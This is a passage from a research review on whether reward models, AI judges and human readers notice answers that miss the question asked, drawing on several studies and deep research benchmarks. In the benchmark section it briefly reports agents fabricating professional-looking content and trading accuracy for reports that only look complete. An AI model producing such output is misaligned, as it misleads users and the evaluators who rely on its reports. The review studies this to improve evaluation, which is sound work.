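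Focus also separates reward models that respond similarly to random prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that random prompts lowered scores by 3.25 standard deviations for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and 3.37 for DPA, a Mistral-based model. On Focus, URM passed 97% of the time and DPA only 75%. Tulu, whose scores depended least on the prompt, passed 51% of the time.

These scores have two weaknesses. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method of producing the answers, but not every item, so some answers counted as wrong may answer the original prompt well enough. The right answer was also produced differently from the three wrong ones, so a grader might recognize it by its style. Running Focus again with the prompt deleted would show how many items a grader can get right without the question.

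The judges in these results date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Grading is also easier when the judge is given the right answer, as GPT-5.4 was when it graded 480 CORE-100 answers without a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot an open question can't give a judge the right answer.

### Style, length and language

It is hard to tell whether a judge favours long or polished answers for their own sake, because longer answers often contain more of what the user wanted. A fair test has to change an answer's form but keep its content. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with translation in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. They asked seven judges, including GPT-5.1, to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In some trials the right answer was in English and the wrong one in another language, and in others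 the languages were swapped.

A judge that paid attention only to content would be equally accurate in both cases. Most judges were more accurate when the right answer was in English, so they leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct. The language of the answers generally affected accuracy more than the language of the question. However, when the question was in a language other than English, M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual grading, almost always favoured answers in that language.

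One possible explanation is that judges prefer predictable text. Zhou and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. M-Prometheus-14B tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but the correlation was modest, and the judge still preferred English when perplexity was equal. Language is an imperfect proxy for fluency, because a well-written Swahili answer is just as fluent as an English one. But the experiment shows that a judge's choice can depend on features unrelated to whether the answer is right.

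The evidence on length is more mixed. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, length accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores between responses to the same HelpSteer prompt. On HelpSteer2, it accounted for more of the variation for some models, including an estimated 18% to 39% for DPA. Neither figure separates a preference for length from a preference for the extra content in longer responses.

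Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared 21 judges on about 50,000 pairs of responses. They asked each judge which response was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the single-attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that the order of the responses strongly influenced. Much of the disagreement came from how the judges weighted the attributes. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, weighted empathy above correctness, while its successor, Gemma-4-31B, weighted following instructions above correctness.

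The average does not show a weakness that matters more for missed questions. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66.0% of the time on whose final answer was correct. They disagreed most about qualities that a grader cannot assess from the surface of the text.

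### Adjusting for style

A leaderboard that ranks models by pairwise choices can try to remove the influence of style statistically. It adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability that model A's answer beats model B's becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + β(z_A − z_B)])).

Here q is a model's underlying quality, and z measures the style of its answer, such as its length or number of headings. β is the effect of style on the choices, estimated from the data. The leaderboard ranks the models by q. If a model won mainly because it wrote longer answers, β accounts for much of that advantage and the model's rank falls.

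The adjustment can correct only for features somebody has measured, and it can overcorrect if longer answers really are more complete. A value of β estimated on one dataset may also be wrong for another. Cao and colleagues found preferred responses tended to be wordier in the Nectar dataset but less wordy in PPE Best-of-K. Even a perfect adjustment would not make a judge better at recognising missed questions. In the drug example, it would remove the 2.5-point advantage for polish, but the clumsy answer would then win only because the judge already gave it 1.5 points more for responsiveness.

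Cao and colleagues tried a broader correction, keeping each judge's judgments on the 87 attributes but learning new weights for them from the labels in each dataset. This raised average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset that had obvious differences in style, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. Many of the labels record human or AI preferences, so a judge that agrees with them more closely will also reproduce any tendency of the labellers to overlook answers that miss the question.

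### Grading with rubrics

A rubric tells the judge which qualities to look for, but the judge can still give most of its weight to the wrong one. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the rubric listed the six attributes that best predicted the labels and left their weighting to the judge. Learning weights for the same six attributes worked better for three of the four judges tested and about equally well for the fourth.

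These rubrics listed general qualities. A rubric written for one question could do more to favor responsive answers, whether a judge uses it to rank answers or to supply rewards in training. For the drug question, it might require the answer to compare deaths on drug A with deaths on drug B in people over 65. The mechanism answer would fail this requirement however well written it was. The rubric has to fit the exact question. In CORE-100, notes meant for a slightly different version of the question led GPT-5.4 to reject nearly all the right answers. Somebody also has to work out what the user wanted before writing the rubric, and an error there would affect every grade.

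### Training reward models to use the prompt

Other remedies change the reward model itself. Mao and colleagues split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. They use the first part to prioritise training pairs, so that the model learns less from pairs whose responses it can rank without the prompt.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a second, smaller model to work backwards from a response to a numerical representation of its prompt. If s(x, y) is the error in this reconstruction, their method in effect replaces the usual reward r with

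r(x, y) − k·s(x, y),

where k sets the size of the penalty. A response from which the prompt is hard to recover therefore loses marks. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the method raised the accuracy of a reward model with 9 billion parameters from 83.22% to 86.83%. When the reward model chose between several drafts, it picked shorter answers that also did better in comparisons adjusted for length.

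The reconstruction score is robust to style. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite good responses in a different style with the same facts, and the original scored higher in 87.7% of cases. But the score was no better than chance at distinguishing responses that raters preferred from those they rejected. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the score adds information the ratings lack. It also suggests that the score mostly detects whether a response is on topic. A model could recover much of the drug question from the mechanism answer, which mentions drug A and its effects but never compares deaths. Refusals can also look off-topic even when refusing is right, so Lu and colleagues switch off the penalty when it conflicts too strongly with the raters' choice.

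The form of the training data may also matter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same response pairs, using either the Bradley-Terry method or training to predict each response's helpfulness rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on ratings lowered their scores by an average of 2.75 standard deviations when given random prompts, compared with 2.00 for the Bradley-Terry models. The difference shrank to 0.40 when both used the settings chosen for Bradley-Terry training. Both kinds of model picked the preferred response in about 75% of ordinary pairs, so that figure alone would not show the difference in how much they used the prompt.

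## Experiments on whether human readers notice

Reward models depend on human raters to notice when an answer misses the question. Users have to notice too, because nobody grades an answer before they read it. More than a decade before chatbots became common, psychologists tested whether listeners notice when a speaker misses the question. Experiments with chatbots and AI search have mostly tested whether people notice false statements or links that don't support the text.

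### A debate answer to a different question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, studied how politicians get away with answering a different question from the one they were asked. In four experiments, 1,139 people watched or heard a staged political debate in which one speaker was asked about his main concerns on one of three subjects (health care, the country's drug problem or the War on Terror). He always gave the same answer, about the cost of health care. It began "I am glad you asked me about this" and ended by naming a main concern, so its form fit all three questions, but it never mentioned drugs or terrorism.

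Afterwards, listeners saw four questions and picked the one they thought the second speaker had been asked. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if a listener picked correctly. They had shown the answer by itself to 48 other people, and 94% of them matched it to the health care question. Another group rated the drug problem closer to health care than the War on Terror was.

The table shows the percentage of listeners who picked the right question.

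| | Asked about health care | Asked about drugs | Asked about the War on Terror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no particular instructions | 88% | 39% | |
| Experiment 1, told to consider whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% | |
| Experiment 1, told to check whether the speakers answered | about 89% | 69% | |
| Experiment 2, sound only | 82% | 54% | 70% |
| Experiment 3 | 84% | 67% | |
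| Experiment 4, question not on screen | 85% | 39% | |
| Experiment 4, question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% | |

Many listeners misremembered the question as one that fitted the answer. In Experiment 1, 40% of those who heard the drug question said it was about health care. Listeners remembered the question better when it was further from the answer. In Experiment 2, 70% remembered the question about the War on Terror, compared with 54% for the one about drugs. This matters for chatbots because their answers are often even closer to the question they miss, as when an answer compares drug A with a placebo instead of drug B.

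The size of the effect is uncertain. The same video clips produced a rate of 39% in Experiments 1 and 4 but 67% in Experiment 3. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the lowest rates are at or near chance.

### Remembering the question and noticing the mismatch

These percentages measure whether people remembered the question, which is not quite the same as noticing that the answer didn't fit it. This affects the two most encouraging results. Viewers in Experiment 4 who had the question on screen could read it throughout the answer, so they might have remembered it without ever comparing the two. Similarly, the people whom Rogers and Norton told to check the answers also knew they would have to recall the questions.

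In Experiment 2, listeners rated how honest, capable, likeable and trustworthy the speaker was. Among those who heard the question about the War on Terror, the ones who remembered it rated him much lower (a correlation of −0.49). For the drug question, remembering it was almost unrelated to the ratings (0.08). Listeners who remembered the drug question either didn't notice the mismatch or noticed it and didn't mind. The detection rates for that question therefore probably overstate how many people noticed the dodge.

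Chat users write the question themselves, and the chat window normally shows it above the answer, so they should forget it less often than people do in a debate. They still have to compare the answer with the question, which is harder in a long report, where the question may be many screens away.

Rogers and Norton suggest that listeners miss dodges partly because they automatically consider whether they like and trust a new speaker, which leaves less attention for whether he answered the question. Their evidence is that listeners given no instructions did not differ significantly from those told to consider whether they liked the speakers. But with about 50 people in each group, the gap between 39% and 25% could easily be real. The explanation may also apply less to chatbot text than to a politician on video.

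Their other explanation applies more readily to chatbots. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, so they expect relevant replies. A listener who hears a reasonable answer on a related subject may therefore give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. Bender and Koller similarly argue that readers attribute intention to text that had none.

### A fluent miss against a clumsy answer

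Experiment 3 included a third version of the debate, in which the speaker answered the health care question in the same words but added pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Listeners rated him 2.78 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated him 3.24 when he fluently answered the drug question by talking about health care, and 3.31 when he fluently answered the question he had been asked. Fluency therefore affected his rating more than answering the question did.

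This is the closest experimental parallel to choosing between the polished mechanism answer and the clumsy answer in the drug example, but it differs in three ways. Listeners rated the speaker, not the answer. Hesitation in speech can suggest dishonesty or ignorance in a way that a spelling mistake may not. Each listener also heard only one version, whereas a rater who compares two written answers to the same prompt is more likely to notice that one of them answers a different question.

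Rogers and Norton changed the question and kept the answer the same, much as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later did with reward models. In Experiment 2, people rated the speaker about half a standard deviation lower when the question was about the War on Terror than when it was about health care. With the drug question, the rating was about 0.16 lower, which was not statistically significant. The reward models' scores fell by more than one standard deviation when the original prompts were replaced with random ones. The figures measure different things, since people rated the speaker and the models scored the quality of the answer, but they give no reason to assume that people are more sensitive to the question than a reward model is.

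### Links that do not support the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations increase trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each asked ten questions of their own choice, received answers from GPT-4 cut to at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Those who saw citations received either valid ones, found through a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, or random ones, taken from the answers to other participants' questions.

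Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. They did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults. Participants read responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. They rated each response for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the responses and their willingness to share them with a friend. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken, irrelevant or invented.

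The two experiments had different results on whether people distinguish good links from bad ones, perhaps because the kinds of bad link differed. A random link in Ding and colleagues' experiment led to a page about someone else's question, so its address could look out of place, whereas an invented reference can look just like a real one on the right subject. Li and Aral also had the larger sample and showed the same people both valid and invalid links, which makes their comparison more precise.

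When Li and Aral analysed each query separately, links significantly increased trust for only three of the nine: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and government policies against inflation. Vaccines were among the six without a significant effect. Links may still have influenced trust in those six, because effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the results suggest that the average should not be applied to every subject.

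Both experiments test unsupported citations. Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, changed the links under an answer without changing its text. Neither team asked people whether the text answered the question, although Li and Aral's rating of completeness comes fairly close.

### Who checks, and what a check can find

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.77%. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one during the ten questions. These figures overstate how much checking people did, because moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the address, counted as a check. Some of these movements may have been accidental, particularly when there were five numbers to pass over.

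People who checked the citations tended to trust the answer less. When they checked random ones, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance. People chose whether to check, so they may have looked at the links because they already doubted the answer, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the same sort of claim more credible when the chatbot had a highly conversational style. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had an optional button that checked whether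 evidence supported the response, and some had to press the button before they could continue. Trust fell only among those who pressed the button, not among those who just saw the icon.

Nearly half of people with the optional button used it, a much higher rate per answer than in Ding and colleagues' experiment. A visible button is easier to use than a footnote, and people who think they are testing a health product may be unusually careful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that checking depends largely on the person. Some participants always checked the facts and others never did, and people continued to rely on chatbot answers even when they had tools to check them.

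The mechanism answer would pass the checks in tools like these, which might make the user more confident in it. A check for missed questions would have to show the user's question next to the part of the response meant to answer it.

### Length and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from academic multiple-choice tests and a trivia collection.

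To measure how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used a statistic called AUC. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer received the higher estimate) / (all such pairs).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A reader might give two right answers estimates of 60% and 80%, and two wrong ones 50% and 70%. The right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations then raise all four estimates by ten points, the reader is more confident but the AUC is still 0.75.

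| | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer being right, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people could. Participants did not see this probability.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest).

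The participants' lack of knowledge explains part of this. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

The model's statements about its own certainty did help. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and when the researchers kept only the cases where such wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and Aral's colour highlighting had a cruder effect, lowering trust even when it marked some passages as certain and others as uncertain.

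Steyvers and colleagues tested factual errors. Every response gave the kind of answer the question called for, so none missed the question. Statements of confidence also wouldn't fix an answer that misses the question, because a model could correctly assign high confidence to every sentence in the mechanism answer.

### From errors and links to missed questions

The experiments differ in what was wrong with the answer and in whether people cared about the question in the first place.

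| | What was wrong | Who chose the question | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Norton | Missed question | Researchers | Which question they had heard, opinion of the speaker |
| Ding and colleagues | Unsupported citations | Participants | Trust in the answer |
| Li and Aral | Unsupported citations | Researchers | Trust, willingness to share |
| Liao and Sundar | Factual error | Participants, from a list | Credibility |
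| Steyvers and colleagues | Factual error | Researchers | Probability that the answer was right |

None of the four experiments with AI answers set out to show people an answer that missed the question. Whether their results extend to such answers depends on what a reader needs in order to notice each fault. A reader usually has to know something about the subject to recognise a false statement, and has to open the cited page to recognise an unsupported citation. Readers can notice many missed questions without doing either. For example, somebody with no medical training can see that a trial of drug A against a placebo did not test drug B. On these grounds, people should be better at noticing missed questions than Steyvers and colleagues' participants were at noticing wrong answers.

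Other misses do take knowledge of the subject to recognise. Someone who reads that drug A eases the load on the heart may conclude that it saves more lives than drug B. They would need to know some medicine to see why that doesn't follow.

The effects of length, links and conversational style are the findings most likely to carry over to answers that miss the question. Each raised readers' confidence in answers that did not deserve it, and nothing in the experiments suggests that this happened only when the answer addressed the question. But a link is unlikely to change the mind of a reader who has noticed that drug B is missing. These features probably do most harm when the reader hasn't noticed that the answer misses the question, and Rogers and Norton's results suggest that this happens most often when the question answered is close to the one asked.

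How often users overlook such misses is unknown. Ding and colleagues' data could provide a first estimate because they include participants' own questions, the answers and the trust ratings. Researchers would need to grade how well each answer addressed its question and check whether participants trusted the misses less. A controlled experiment could show the same chatbot answer under two different questions, as Rogers and Norton did with their speaker, and ask readers what they learned from it about the question shown. This would measure whether readers notice the mismatch, whereas a memory test can only show whether they remember the question.

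## Benchmarks that grade long cited reports

Several research groups have built benchmarks to grade the long, cited reports that deep research agents write. Most measure more than one quality, and an agent that does best on one measure often does poorly on another. Few give a separate score for whether a report answers the question asked.

### How a deep research benchmark works

These benchmarks use tasks that have no short right answer, such as comparing how three famous investors think. Each agent writes a report on every task, and an automatic judge grades each one. The grade usually combines an overall quality score, a citation check and a rubric.

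For an overall quality score, the judge rates general qualities of the report. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) did this for four commercial systems, using 100 queries for each. On a scale from 0 to 4, Gemini's reports scored highest for clarity (3.50) but lowest for overall quality (2.93). The rating closest to responsiveness is comprehensiveness, which measures whether a report covers its topic without major omissions. A general overview of two drugs could get full marks for comprehensiveness without comparing deaths between them.

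A citation check splits the report into claims and tests whether the linked pages support them. A simple check skips every sentence that has no link. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, also check sentences that rely on a link given earlier. If C(s) is the set of pages that sentence s cites and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the judge checks s against

V(s) = C(s) ∪ (all pages cited by the sentences in R(s)).

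Suppose one sentence says that layered solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency and links to a page. If the next sentence attributes this to the layering without a link, the judge checks it against the same page. Neither version of the check compares the report with the user's request, so neither can detect that the report missed the question.

A rubric comes closest to doing so, because its requirements can include the thing the user asked for. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, calculate a report's score as

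score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wᵢ is the weight of requirement i, from −5 to 5, and mᵢ is 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Negative weights are for faults such as false statements, so a report loses marks if it contains them.

Because the score is an average, a report can do well without answering the question. The rubric below, for the drug question, is invented.

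| Requirement | Weight | General overview of both drugs | Clumsy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares deaths on drug A and drug B in people over 65 | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains how the drugs work | 3 | met | not met |
| Lists the main side effects | 3 | met | not met |
| Cites trials or medicines regulators | 3 | met | met |
| Is well organised and easy to read | 2 | met | not met |
| Score | | 11/16 = 69% | 8/16 = 50% |

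The overview wins although it fails the requirement with the greatest weight. Sharma and colleagues call requirements weighted 4 or 5 mandatory and regard a response that fails one as fundamentally flawed. Their formula lowers the score of such a response, but it can still beat one that meets every mandatory requirement.

### FINDER and its competing rankings

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a benchmark called FINDER. It uses the 100 tasks of an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, half in English and half in Chinese. Seven experts rewrote the requests in more detail and wrote a checklist for each task. Zhang and colleagues then used a language model to refine the checklists and remove unclear or irrelevant items, which left 419 items, or three to five per task.

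The table shows some of the main results. The overall quality score includes instruction following, along with comprehensiveness, depth and readability.

| | Overall quality | Instruction following | Citation accuracy | Checklist items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 50.95 | 50.55 | 57.09% | 63.01% |
| Kimi K2 | 48.28 | 51.08 | not available | 66.59% |
| O3 Deep Research | 46.25 | 49.87 | 65.98% | 57.52% |
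| MiroFlow, English tasks | 42.20 | 47.55 | 22.73% | 72.19% |
| MiroFlow, Chinese tasks | 41.28 | 44.92 | 16.67% | 54.80% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.06 | 35.02 | 18.18% | 67.54% |

Gemini has the best overall quality, O3 has the most accurate citations, and MiroFlow has the best checklist result, on English tasks. Tongyi DeepResearch has the lowest overall quality of all the systems tested, including those not shown, but it passed more checklist items than any system except MiroFlow in English.

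MiroFlow passed 72.19% of checklist items on the English tasks but only 54.80% on the Chinese ones, an average of about 63.5%. Gemini has a single figure, 63.01%, which appears to cover both languages. If so, the two systems did about equally well on the checklist, despite MiroFlow's higher English score. The checklist and overall quality measures still disagree, because Gemini was roughly nine points ahead on overall quality.

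Both measures have weaknesses. The judge scores overall quality by comparing each report with a reference report written by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. This may favour reports that resemble Gemini's, including Gemini's own.

The checklist measures more than responsiveness. One task is to explain what role the need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty, plays in people's acceptance of misinformation. Its checklist requires the report to discuss standard scales for measuring this need and to propose practical interventions, although the request mentions neither. A report could explain this role well and still fail both items.

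### The case that comprehension is not the main problem

Zhang and colleagues also examined why reports failed. Five language models described the failures in about 1,000 reports, and these descriptions produced 51 concepts after merging. With help from human experts, the researchers reduced the concepts to a taxonomy of 14 failure types, called DEFT.

| Failure type | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
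| Fabricated content that looks professional | 18.95% |
| Too little information from outside sources | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Wrong style, tone, format or cultural context | 10.73% |
| Failure to understand requirements | 10.55% |
| Failure to verify sources or cross-check data | 8.72% |
| Eight other types together | 23.66% |

They conclude that agents struggle with finding, combining and verifying evidence, and with adapting their plans, but not with understanding the task. The shares give this some support, since the two largest failure types both concern evidence and together are more than three times as common as failures to understand requirements.

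Other benchmarks have produced similar results. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks with user-supplied files and a fixed collection of web pages. Reports written with GPT-4.1 met 83.0% of the requirements on a checklist derived from the request, but the sources supported only 56.4% of their claims. Xie and colleagues observe that some models sacrifice accuracy to produce reports that look complete. They also traced the causes of failure for five models, and fabrication was the most common cause for most of them.

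Agents may also misread their sources. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separate, for instance, unsupported assertions from partly inaccurate ones. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%. Some errors may come from confusing neighbouring categories, but a model that often misclassifies claims could fully understand a user's question and still give a wrong account of the evidence.

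### How far the failure shares support it

The figure of 10.55% is a share of failures, and many reports contain several. The published scores allow a rough conversion into a share of reports. Zhang and colleagues sort the 14 types into three groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation) and turn each system's failure count in a group into a score:

S = 100 cos(πE/200),

where E is the number of failures in 100 reports. Gemini's score of 89.80 for reasoning therefore corresponds to 29 failures. Working backwards in this way for all 12 systems gives an average of about two failures per report. If 10.55% of these are failures to understand requirements, and no report has more than one of them, such a failure occurs in roughly one report in five. That is well below the rate for fabrication, but too high to dismiss.

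The rewritten requests may also have made misreading rarer than it would be in ordinary use. One original task was only to say what the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger are. The new version adds a request for similarities and differences, names aspects to compare, such as risk management, and requires specific investment cases. An agent given this version no longer has to work out whether the user wants a comparison. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, agents' scores fell sharply when details were removed from requests, which suggests that the added details matter.

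Longer requests can cause misunderstandings too. One task asked for a ranking of the top ten research groups in quantum networks and specified the data sources and weights to use. An agent called AFM explained in detail how to do such a study but named no groups. Zhang and colleagues think it mistook an instruction to do the research for a request for advice on method. The detailed instructions about method may have encouraged this mistake.

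The boundaries between failure types also affect the count. Another task asked for a complete engineering design for a system that isolates equipment from vibration, covering its structure, manufacture, control and management. O3 Deep Research wrote about hardware and the choice of sensors and left out most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues classify this as limited analytical scope, although the user would say it answered part of the question. Failures of style and format can also follow from a misunderstanding, and in their data the two tended to occur together.

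Language models did much of the labelling, and they may fail to notice when a report misses the question, as automatic judges sometimes do. Human experts agreed well with the model that labelled reports from two of the agents, with agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But these scores cover only the three broad groups, so they don't show whether people and models agreed on which reports had misunderstood the request.

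DR³-Eval is also poorly suited to measuring misunderstanding. Xie and colleagues started with 280 candidate tasks and discarded 105 because they had several plausible interpretations or no unique solution. They then sorted every failure into retrieval errors, reasoning errors and fabrication, with no category for misreading the request.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Zhang and colleagues draw, namely that agents fail on evidence more often than on comprehension when a request spells out what the user wants. They could test whether this also holds for ordinary requests by applying DEFT to reports on the original, shorter versions of the same 100 tasks. They compared quality and citations on the two versions, but not the types of failure.

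### Scoring the request separately

DEER, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, scores request fulfilment separately. Its 50 tasks cover 13 fields. Experts made the tasks from difficult exam questions by removing anything that gave away the answer and asking for a report on the underlying subject. The judge, GPT-5.2, scores every report from 1 to 10 on the same 101 rubric items, using notes that experts wrote for each task. These items cover five aspects of a report, and a separate check covers its evidence.

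| | Request fulfilment | Structure | Format and style | Reliability of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning without search | 5.08 | 6.89 | 7.92 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep research | 4.51 | 5.89 | 7.17 | 5.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning without search | 4.96 | 7.11 | 8.11 | 2.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 4.66 | 6.53 | 7.41 | 5.90 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning without search | 5.03 | 6.65 | 7.92 | 1.14 |
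| Qwen3-235B, deep research | 4.22 | 5.12 | 7.05 | 6.44 |

Every system scored much lower for request fulfilment than for format and style. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the systems' ability to meet an expert's request is less mature than their presentation. The rubric may account for part of the gap, because a 5 on a demanding item can reflect better work than a 7 on an easy one. The request fulfilment score also covers whether a report states its scope and assumptions, which the agents did particularly badly on, although a report can answer the question without stating either.

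Comparisons within a column avoid the first problem because every system gets the same items. As deep research agents, all three models in the table gave far more reliable evidence but fulfilled the request less well than when they reasoned without searching. Han and colleagues suggest that combining many outside sources can blur the definition of the problem, which fits the idea that an agent drifts from the user's question towards whatever its sources discuss. But the deep research versions also plan and assemble their reports differently, so search may not be the only cause. GPT-5.2's score barely changed when it was simply allowed to search, going from 5.54 to 5.50.

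Han and colleagues tested the judges on 45 reports, each with two expert ratings. When five automatic judges gave only an overall impression, they agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better 68% of the time. Agreement was 77% with a list of broad dimensions, 76% with the detailed rubric, and 84% with the rubric plus the experts' notes on each task. Notes on what a good answer to the particular question should contain evidently helped the judges more than a longer list of general qualities.

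Such notes take experts a lot of time, and having a model elaborate a rubric can make it worse. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the best judge agreed with human graders on Gemini's reports, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding short examples to their human-written requirements, without rewriting them, raised agreement from 0.73 to 0.76. When a language model expanded the requirements with qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

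### Stated and unstated requirements

ResearchRubrics separates explicit requirements, which the user asked for, from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect anyway. If a user asks for a comparison of two products and a recommendation, the recommendation is an explicit requirement. If a user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, mentioning side effects or costs is an implicit one. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 requirements, all written by people, with 20 to 43 requirements per prompt.

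| | Rubric score | Citations per report | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 111 | 81% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 31 | 90% |

OpenAI's agent scored 66.4% on the rubric. Perplexity's citations were more accurate than Gemini's, but its reports met fewer of the requirements, so grading on citation accuracy alone would have favoured Perplexity.

Sharma and colleagues report that implicit requirements and information synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of failures. The agents did much better at retrieving facts the user explicitly requested and at communicating clearly. This seems to support the view that agents follow explicit requests and struggle mainly with requirements users don't state.

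The breakdown shows what share of a report's failures came from each type of requirement, so it partly reflects how many requirements of each type there were. Implicit requirements were among the most common. If a rubric had ten implicit requirements and two about references, an agent that failed half of each would fail five implicit ones and only one about references.

Most of the implicit requirements that agents failed were optional, such as details that distinguish an excellent report from an adequate one. Among explicit requirements, failures were concentrated in the mandatory ones. Agents may therefore fail explicit requests less often, but those failures are more likely to leave the user without an answer.

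LIFESEARCH has a similar design, with 4,014 requirements for its 203 tasks. About 40% of the requirements name a particular value, event or document, which makes it harder for a report to pass just by sounding plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 63.4%, but scored below 50% on 41 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second with 56.1%, and the other ten agents scored below 50%.

Besides agents asking questions that nobody could answer, Wang and colleagues describe two failures that can make a report miss the user's question. A fluent summary can cover the general topic but omit the names, figures, dates or sources that the user requested. Agents also sometimes report current figures when the user asked about an earlier date. The report then answers a related question instead of the user's, even if the current figure is true and the linked page supports it.

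Wang and colleagues don't say how often either failure occurs, and readers can't tell from the overall score. Their rubrics assess seven qualities, including whether the report resolves the user's question or decision, but the score combines all seven. A report that scores 63% may have answered the main question but missed some details, or supplied many details without answering it.

The checks of the judge support its rankings of agents more strongly than its verdicts on single reports. People ranked seven agents' reports on 30 tasks, and their ranking was close to the one from the rubrics (a rank correlation of 0.89). The judge agreed with human experts on 84.25% of individual requirements. With about 20 requirements per task, that means roughly three wrong verdicts per report. These errors may largely cancel out over 203 tasks, but in a single report one of them could concern the main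 question.

### Grading by the standards of a workplace

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

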